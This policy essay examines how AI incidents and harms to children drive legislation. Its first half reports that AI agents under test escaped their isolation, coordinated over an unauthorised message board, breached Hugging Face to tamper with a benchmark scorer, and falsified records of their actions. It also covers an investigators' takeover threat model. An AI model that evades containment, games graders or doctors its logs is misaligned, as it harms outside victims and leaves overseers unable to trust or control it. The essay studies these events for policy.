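Laboratory tests seem to have the least political force. Researchers usually have to build a situation in which misbehaving would help the model reach its goal, for example by putting an obstacle in its way and leaving a forbidden route open. Sceptics can reply that the model was only acting out a scenario the researchers wrote. The share of runs in which a model misbehaves can also change a lot with the wording of its instructions, so critics can attribute a high rate to the wording. Nobody gets hurt, and the developer can promise to fix the fault before release. Some of these objections are right in particular cases, and researchers cannot design a test that avoids them all, because a test that reproduced the danger in full would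 be a real incident.

Before the breach, Britain's AI Security Institute had found that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, could sustain long hacking operations in simulated networks. OpenAI (2026) wrote afterwards that the incident implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". No American politician seems to have introduced a bill in response to the simulations.

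A real incident inside a company is more convincing than a staged test, but the company decides whether to disclose it. OpenAI's agents first left one another unauthorised messages on 12 May, during training. A team at the company noticed some of this behaviour in late May, and its security staff dealt with a related outage in early July without understanding what the messages meant. These events had no political effect at the time because the public did not learn of them until August.

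Incidents that harm an outsider have the most influence, partly because the victim has its own reasons to speak publicly. The agents' conduct in May and July differed in degree, but it became public because of the breach of another company.

Resignations probably come second. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in early September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he seems to have given up money, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as advertising for his employer. But legislators mainly learn from a resignation what one well-placed person believes, not which particular fault to correct. Coxon also quit the same week OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, so the separate effect of his resignation on Congress is hard to estimate.

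This ranking is based on a handful of cases, and the kinds of evidence reinforce one another. For example, a resignation that would have drawn little notice in 2024 had more influence when it came seven weeks after a breach.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products to measure the models' full abilities. The models, running as agents, were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got round both restrictions, shared what they found and began looking outside the company for anything that might help them pass the benchmark. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

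Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. It knew an AI agent was responsible but apparently not whose it was. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began. The company connected the alarm to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. The agents had meanwhile gone on to attack OpenAI's own network.

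The order of events matters to anyone who expects companies to report such incidents themselves. If the agents had chosen a victim that noticed nothing or preferred to keep quiet, the public might have found out much later or never. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

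Attribution was unusually good, since the company that built the agents confirmed what they had done and had records of their written reasoning.

### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. Neither group took payment. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

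*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on the benchmark. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of that effort. An internal research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 per cent.

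The investigators also corrected the early explanation for the attack. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have thought of this as cheating. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out a general way to produce the answers within four hours. The agents then mistakenly worried that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Most agents that gave a reason for joining the attack said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

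Some agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and they succeeded in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the examples were small trials that a reader could easily spot. The falsifications were aimed at the scorer, and Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A human reviewer might still have to rely on the same records.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour during one week. This excluded how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went and whether the planned remedies were adequate. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The public therefore has a fairly independent account of what the agents did, but relies on OpenAI to explain why nobody stopped them. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. It wants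 investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also suggests quicker, narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts first. Lawmakers had introduced bills by the time the corrected account of the agents' motives appeared, five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

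### A warning shot or a badly run test

OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, went further in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, judging it more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She meant that agents as capable as these might soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and then corrupt the company's newer models and monitoring systems. She doubted that there would be another warning as clear, since later agents might take more care to fool people and companies might conceal what they found. Her estimate is a judgement that doesn't rest on an agreed scale, and one reader objected that most routes to a takeover would not exist within six months.

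Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, was much less impressed. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that a system "was directed to do something, and then did it". His objection has some merit, because OpenAI had told the models to hack and had removed safeguards. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. A reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not run the test on isolated machines.

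OpenAI had told the agents to hack practice targets, but nobody had told them to attack another company. Some of them noted the difference in their written reasoning. One wrote that attacking an unrelated service was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. This fits the definition of misaligned behaviour, even if better isolation would have prevented the harm. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

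The two diagnoses lead to different laws. A security failure calls for rules on how companies isolate and monitor the models they test, while an alignment failure might justify limits on training models that behave this way at all. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is sharing AI models, drew a third conclusion, that safety requires broad access to AI for defenders everywhere. Gwern's point that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than a fact applies here even though the facts were unusually well documented.

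### Incidents at other companies

Other companies soon reported their own incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic case in September. Later that month, OpenAI revealed that its agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website, according to Nextgov.

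The Anthropic incidents started before the Hugging Face breach but became known after it. The rise in disclosures over the summer may therefore overstate how quickly misbehaviour was increasing, because companies had begun to look harder for it and had more reason to publish.

Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites one account that put the number of incidents across the leading developers in the tens of thousands. A count that large presumably includes many trivial events, such as an agent reading a file outside its assigned folder. It also makes these incidents harder to fit to Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which has to be relatively rare. OpenAI had written in July that it expected such incidents to become more common.

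### The record of responses

Many of the official responses used ideas that predated the breach, and the few with legal force relied on existing laws.

| Response | Date | Did it exist before the breach? | Does it bind anyone? | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Unclear | No | In a House committee |
| House audit bill | Late July | Probably, as a June draft | No | Under revision |
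| State attorneys general's inquiries | From 3 August | The laws did | Yes, through subpoenas to OpenAI | Open in October |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune talks | September | Unclear | No | Left to the next Congress |
| Warner's bill | 29 September | A related testing proposal predated OpenAI's disclosure | No | Blocked |
| White House accord | 29 September | Probably not | No, it is voluntary | Still only a pledge |
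| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Confirmed 30 September | The inquiry may have | The FTC can demand documents | Open in October |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | 1 October | Probably not | No | Likely to return in the next Congress |

Bills that Congress does not pass by early January lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Ted Lieu's office (2026), in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, said the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)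 adds that the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, and the model that carried out most of it was never meant for release. Perhaps Lieu and Moran already had much of the text and introduced it when the breach made news, as Kingdon would predict, or perhaps they wrote it in two days and missed the problem. The bill was still in committee in late November. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session between the November election and the start of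 the new Congress.

Six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits in the same week. IBTimes UK's *US Lawmakers Push AI 'Kill Switch' After Horrifying 'Rogue' ChatGPT Incident* reports that the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. Their proposal was very probably the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a June draft and has a House bill number eight higher than the Kill Switch Act's. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December the bill's Democratic author was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican partner.

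Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had proposed that the National Security Agency test the most powerful models prior to release. He said afterwards that the incident was "precisely why we need secure testing". But tests before release and audits before deployment might not have caught an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release.

Two proposals fit the facts better. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a developer's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Agent Accountability Act, from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make developers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew or should have known that an agent could hack. It would also extend existing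 computer crime law to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported its introduction on 1 October. MeriTalk quoted Murphy as saying that executives should "face prison time" for the damage.

Liability would not require a government agency to understand the models in advance. But a court would have to decide what precautions were reasonable for systems that surprise their developers, and the first judgment could take years.

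### How the Senate talks stalled

The negotiation with the best chance of producing a law involved the Senate majority leader John Thune and the Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

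These terms were much tougher than the voluntary review the White House had settled for in the spring. They suggest that opinion among senior Republicans had moved, though the terms came from unnamed aides and a lobbyist while talks were still going on.

The bipartisan talks gained and then lost momentum within three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were again arguing over how far to go. By 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut". The same day, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate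 AI but that passing a law might be slow.

On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that no committee would act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By late November, he hoped for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

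Also on 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz objected, Warner's office told Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. There was no vote, so the failure reveals little about how many senators supported the bill. Senators often use the procedure knowing it will fail, because it forces an opponent to object in public. Cruz was negotiating a rival bill, so his objection does not show that he opposed all AI regulation.

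### The accord and the investigations

On the day both Senate efforts ran into trouble, the White House announced its own response, an accord President Trump signed with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes the accord's main measures as voluntary, including internal and external auditors to assess safety, though the accord left room for later regulation. The breach alone cannot explain the accord, because by September the companies' leaders were themselves discussing whether to slow development.

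An accord can also reduce the pressure for a law, because legislators who dislike regulation can cite it as evidence that companies are already acting. That pressure showed little sign of easing among Democrats, who were still promising legislation in December.

State attorneys general acted sooner. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure, 15 of them told the company to preserve its records and said it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company on 20 August, and California's did so on 30 September. Dempsey thinks much of the official activity after the breach may be "churn" but that some of it could have real effects. The subpoenas could well have such effects, because OpenAI has to answer them and they could reveal facts that METR and Redwood had no mandate to examine.

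An official at the FTC, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If so, the breach cannot have started the inquiry, even though the FTC's confirmation came after OpenAI's disclosure. The breach may still have widened the inquiry or made it public.

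### The companies' own pauses

The companies restricted their own work before any government required it. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that it had already tightened controls on its research systems, which slowed research. It also isolated the internal model and delayed some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

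Companies can act this fast because a few executives can give the order. They also knew more than Congress did, and they had a commercial reason to hurry because customers and attorneys general were watching.

But the companies decided how long the pauses lasted, and the problem continued afterwards. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions again, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused most training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to the agents that had probed government websites. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,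 said that month that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

A company that pauses alone also risks losing ground to one that does not. On 4 September, three state legislators who had written AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois proposed a way to avoid this problem. They asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, which outsiders would verify. Their reason, quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), was that AI progress would probably "exceed the current speed of government action". They did not see the pact as a replacement for laws.

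Hawley opposed that kind of arrangement, telling a Senate hearing on 30 September that companies should get no exemption from competition law and no part in writing the rules. So two groups of legislators were equally alarmed by the breach, but one asked the companies to coordinate and the other wanted to stop them from doing so.

### Did a window open?

On one reading, the breach opened a policy window, but opponents and the calendar prevented legislation. The majority leader of a party that had mostly resisted AI regulation was discussing a power to stop releases. Members of both parties had endorsed shutdown powers, audits and criminal liability, and Cruz said he wanted to go ahead. Ordinary obstacles stopped them, including disputes over testing and preemption and an election that sent members home in October. If the breach had come in February, the Senate might have had time to settle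 those disputes, as Congress did after the Exxon Valdez spill.

Alternatively, the breach may have raised attention without creating an opportunity to change policy. A law may have been impossible to pass throughout, because the president could still veto any bill. Trump repeatedly rejected new AI regulation after the breach, and the Senate talks never produced a public text that he or anyone else had to take a position on. New bills are weak evidence of such an opportunity because they take little effort to introduce. The Kill Switch Act was the 9,917th bill that House members had introduced in that Congress, and most of the others will not become law either.

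Herweg's distinction between an agenda window and a decision window reconciles much of the evidence. Misaligned behaviour reached the agenda in July and stayed there, but nobody assembled the votes and presidential support needed for a decision. The blocked-window reading is right about the Senate's interest, but it also assumes that Trump would have signed a bill or that two-thirds of each chamber would have overridden his veto. Nothing in the public record of 2026 makes either likely. Some of the other obstacles will be smaller in 2027 because Democrats will control both chambers, but Trump will still be able to veto a bill.

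The breach also led House members from both parties to set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. The caucus plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence services to find out what went wrong and advise Congress. Democrats and outside groups also signalled that their oversight agenda would include companies' disclosure of safety incidents. A caucus has no legal powers, but it might reduce the time Congress has to rely on a company's own account, as it relied on OpenAI's for weeks in the summer.

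### Whether repetition strengthens concern

By October the public had heard about breaches at several companies and attempts on federal websites. People might have grown more worried with each incident, or they might have got used to them.

The available polls can't establish whether the breach or later incidents made the public more worried about AI. An AP-NORC survey in September, after the breach, found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", but this measures a general view of AI's pace. Without a June result for the same question, nobody can tell whether the breach raised that figure, or, without a December result, whether later incidents raised it further. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but that figure combines worries about rogue agents with worries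 about electricity bills.

Officials' reactions are better documented than the public's. If the breach had been a passing shock, activity in Congress should have peaked in late July and then declined. Instead, the Senate talks were busiest seven weeks later, after the METR report and further disclosures, and new AI bills and drafts were still circulating in December. California's attorney general announced an investigation into one incident in early September and by the end of the month was investigating "incidents". This suggests that officials who track a problem do keep count of incidents. Some of the activity may have been due more to the autumn elections than to the agents, though, and the two influences are difficult to separate.

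There are also signs that incidents are causing less alarm. The Senate talks stalled within days of the news that OpenAI's agents had targeted government websites, which in July might have seemed more alarming than an attack on a technology company. After tens of thousands of incidents, another agent escaping its test environment is hardly unexpected, and the next incident may have to hurt people outside the technology industry to get Congress's full attention.

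## Harm to children

The Take It Down Act of May 2025, whose best-known supporters included two teenage girls, made it a federal crime to post intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That October, California adopted a law on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, after parents had blamed chatbots for their children's deaths. In 2026 the European Union banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without consent. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law in response to that year's cyberattacks or escaped agents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents.

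These laws deal with two harms. In the first, a company's chatbot talks to a child about self-harm, and the dispute is over what the company should have done to prevent or interrupt the conversation. The usual remedies are warnings, design requirements, age limits and damages. In the second, someone uses AI to make a sexual picture of a real child. Such pictures are already illegal in many countries, so legislators can extend existing criminal law, order websites to remove the pictures or ban the tools.

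### A parent, a product and a record of the conversation

In September 2025 Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the United States to sue an AI company for wrongful death over a child's suicide. Her son, Sewell Setzer, was 14. She says he spent his last months in a virtual romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters. She had not known about it, and *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) notes that the service had no way to tell her.

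Testimony like Garcia's shows senators who was hurt and which product was involved, and it comes from a mother whom few of them would want to contradict. A laboratory test of a misaligned model lacks most of these features. Every legislator also represents parents, and Senator Josh Hawley has claimed that more than 70 per cent of American children use such products. Both parties have reasons to act, since the same bill can let Republicans defend the family and Democrats restrain a powerful industry.

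Harm to a child is easier to attribute to AI than a pandemic or a cyberattack, because the chatbot conversation usually survives. But the transcript does not show whether the chatbot caused a death. According to The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some of those users would have been in danger without a chatbot, so each case has to be judged on its own evidence.

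The families can also sue under existing law, without a new AI statute. They argue that a chatbot is a product with a defective design, and that the company failed to warn users, acted negligently or marketed the product deceptively, according to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*. In March 2026, Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* suggested that the suits could push Congress to set federal standards before judges did so through their rulings.

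These cases usually become public when the family sues, not when the child dies. Juliana Peralta, who was 13, died in November 2023, three months before Sewell, but her family sued after Garcia did. Her death had no political effect in the meantime because hardly anyone knew a chatbot might be involved.

### What the families allege and what courts have decided

Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. *AI Preemption Takes Center Stage, AI Chatbots Under Fire*, a newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, overstated the ruling when it reported that the judge had rejected the idea that chatbots have free-speech rights. Garcia agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided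 whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16 in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, some with more than 90 per cent confidence, but never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. If both numbers are right, the dispute is over whether referrals were enough.

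OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argues Adam broke its terms of service and had suicidal thoughts for years before using the product. The family's lawyer called the response disturbing and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

More families have sued since. Seven suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, and on 16 October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) lists product liability, negligence and wrongful death among the claims. The complaints may resemble one another because the products share a fault, or because lawyers copy arguments that have worked before.

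States have also begun to sue. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to a report linked from CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. A state can usually pursue a case for longer than a family can, and has less reason to accept a private settlement.

### SB 243 and the federal inquiry

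California's SB 243 is the clearest case of a law that followed the chatbot deaths. A state senator introduced it in January 2025, three months after Garcia's suit, and Garcia supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue.

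The Raine lawsuit was filed after SB 243 had passed one chamber, so it may have won votes in the last few weeks but cannot have been the origin of the law. On the day Governor Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he thought it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. Both bills reached the same governor after the same deaths, so the different outcomes suggest that the demands on companies mattered as much as sympathy for the parents.

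The federal response began in September 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to young users. The commission used its power to conduct studies. Such a study can lead to a report or provide evidence for a later case, but it does not by itself impose rules on a company's product.

The companies moved faster than the legislators. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. Character.AI announced at the end of October that it would stop offering minors open-ended conversations, one day after senators introduced a bill to ban such conversations. But companies can reverse such changes, and OpenAI loosened some of its mental-health restrictions within about a month.

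### Federal bills on chatbots

Before Character.AI's announcement, Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18 and make companies check users' ages. On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 22 votes to 0, with several bereaved parents in the room (Newsmax, *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids*, 2026).

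The vote was unanimous despite some disagreement. Before voting, the committee had narrowed the age checks to companion chatbots and softened a criminal offence that would have covered merely offering a chatbot that might hold sexual conversations with a child. It had also raised the maximum fine to $250,000 per offence. Ted Cruz voted for the bill but said it needed more work. The same week, he had introduced a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, which relies on parental controls and consent instead of a ban. In June two of that bill's sponsors, John Curtis and Adam Schiff, proposed another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

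The House passed a package of online child-safety measures by a large majority on 29 June. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) warned that differences with the Senate's versions left its future unclear. A Senate committee then approved four bills of its own, including provisions on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless". Both chambers wanted a law to protect children online, but they had not agreed on one by the November election.

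### Uneven results in the states

Nebraska's legislature unanimously passed a chatbot law in April 2026, as part of a bill that also protects farmers' data. The law requires chatbots to tell minors that they are talking to AI and sets safeguards against harmful content. In Kansas, the Senate passed a related measure on age checks in app stores, but the House declined to take it up after technology lobbyists had spoken with several members, according to HPPR's *After failing to pass online protections for minors, Kansas lawmakers appear eager* (2026). Kansas lawmakers from both parties want to try again in 2027.

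Ohio is a closer test because its bill concerns the same harm as the lawsuits. The bill would let the state investigate developers whose systems encourage suicide or violence, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. It has sponsors from both parties, but WOWO's *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* reported that it would probably fail because a committee chairman thought none of the eight AI bills before him was ready. By then the parents of a 13-year-old, who survived, had also sued Google over conversations with its Gemini chatbot, but the lawsuit evidently had not persuaded him.

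The companies also influence the laws that do pass. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products. A legislature can therefore pass a chatbot safety law that has little effect on the chatbots most children use.

### The Take It Down Act

In autumn 2023, pupils at schools in Texas and New Jersey discovered that classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. Elliston Berry in Texas and Francesca Mani in New Jersey, both 14 at the time, began to campaign with their mothers. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not pass it before that Congress ended, so the sponsors had to reintroduce it in January. First Lady Melania Trump then began to campaign for it. The House passed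 the bill by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

The act's criminal offence, which covers both real and AI-made images, applied immediately. Websites had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) cites a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children had sexual deepfakes made of them in 2025.

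The act protects people of every age and puts no duty on the developers of image models. It is a law about publishing images, which Congress extended to AI-generated images. That probably helped it pass, because legislators could build on older bills against "revenge porn" and did not have to decide how to regulate AI.

### The Grok scandal

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or with fewer clothes. The images showed minors as well as public figures such as Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) estimates that Grok helped make millions of explicit images.

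Regulators responded within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general did so two days later, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. They could move quickly because the laws they relied on were already in force. X restricted the feature in mid-January.

The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January without a recorded vote. The bill would let people sue for $150,000 or more if someone knowingly makes or shares sexual deepfakes of them. The Take It Down Act gives victims no such right. The Senate had already passed the same proposal in 2024, which the scandal revived.

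The House has not voted on the bill. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* reported that supporters, including the media personality Paris Hilton, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Stall AOC's Paris Hilton-Backed Bill* relays a Politico report that Republican leaders did not want to give a victory to the bill's Democratic sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Those leaders have not confirmed this, and Speaker Mike Johnson had earlier said he supported the bill. If the report is right, a recent scandal, a ready-made proposal and support from both parties were not enough to bring a vote when the leadership had a reason to wait.

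### The European ban

The EU's timing was luckier, because it was already considering changes to the AI Act when the Grok scandal broke. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to simplify the Act and postpone some of its duties. Legislators needed to pass it before 2 August 2026, when those duties would otherwise have begun. After the scandal, members of the European Parliament added a ban on "nudification" tools to the package. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the ban's architects, told Entrevue that the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem through its rules for platforms.

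The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced a political agreement on 7 May. The resulting regulation entered into force on 27 July, and its ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent has applied since 2 December. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell a system for this purpose or offer one without reasonable safeguards, and that users may not use a system to make such content. Unlike the Take It Down Act, the ban applies to the AI system itself, so a general-purpose image model with weak safeguards could break it.

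Fines under the EU ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible that day. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* adds that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, fifteen months after the deadline.

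### From event to binding rule

The time from event to rule depends on which event is chosen as the start, and on whether the end is the date a law passes or the date it begins to apply. The table gives the time to each date. For unfinished cases, it gives the time up to early December 2026.

| Public event | Rule | Did a text exist before the event? | Time until adoption | Time until it applied |
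|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | California's SB 243 | Apparently not | 12 months | 14 months |
| Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | California's SB 243 | Yes | 7 weeks | 4 months |
| Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | A federal chatbot law | No | None after 25 months | – |
| School deepfakes, autumn 2023 | Take It Down Act | Partly, in older bills on intimate images | About 18 months | At once for the crime, about 30 months for removal duties |
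| Grok scandal, January 2026 | EU ban | The omnibus did, but not the ban | About 6 months | 11 months |
| Grok scandal, January 2026 | DEFIANCE Act | Yes | None after 11 months | – |

In the table, adoption of the EU ban refers to the months just before the regulation entered into force. The seven weeks between the Raine lawsuit and SB 243 overstate how quickly legislators responded, because the bill was already seven months old. The EU ban is the fastest rule in the table whose content came after the event, but it was part of a package that had to pass by August anyway. Without that deadline, it would probably have taken longer.

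### Is this the most productive trigger?

Buchanan said in the summer that the Take It Down Act was the only AI bill the 119th Congress had passed. This was very probably still true of stand-alone laws in early December. The DEFIANCE Act had not had a House vote by mid-November, and on 24 November WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) still listed children's safety on chatbots among the subjects of bills the firm expected in the next Congress. The count excludes the annual defence acts, which also contain provisions on military AI.

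Harm to children has arguably produced more binding laws on AI products than any other trigger so far. It has led to a federal statute, a European ban and several state laws, while the cyber trigger has mainly led to executive action.

Child safety stands out because laws on it pass at all, but the case that harm to children leads to fast policy change is weaker. Congress took about eighteen months to pass the Take It Down Act, compared with ten months to pass a cyber reporting law after Colonial Pipeline shut down. The White House issued its order on voluntary model reviews eight weeks after Bessent's meeting with the banks.

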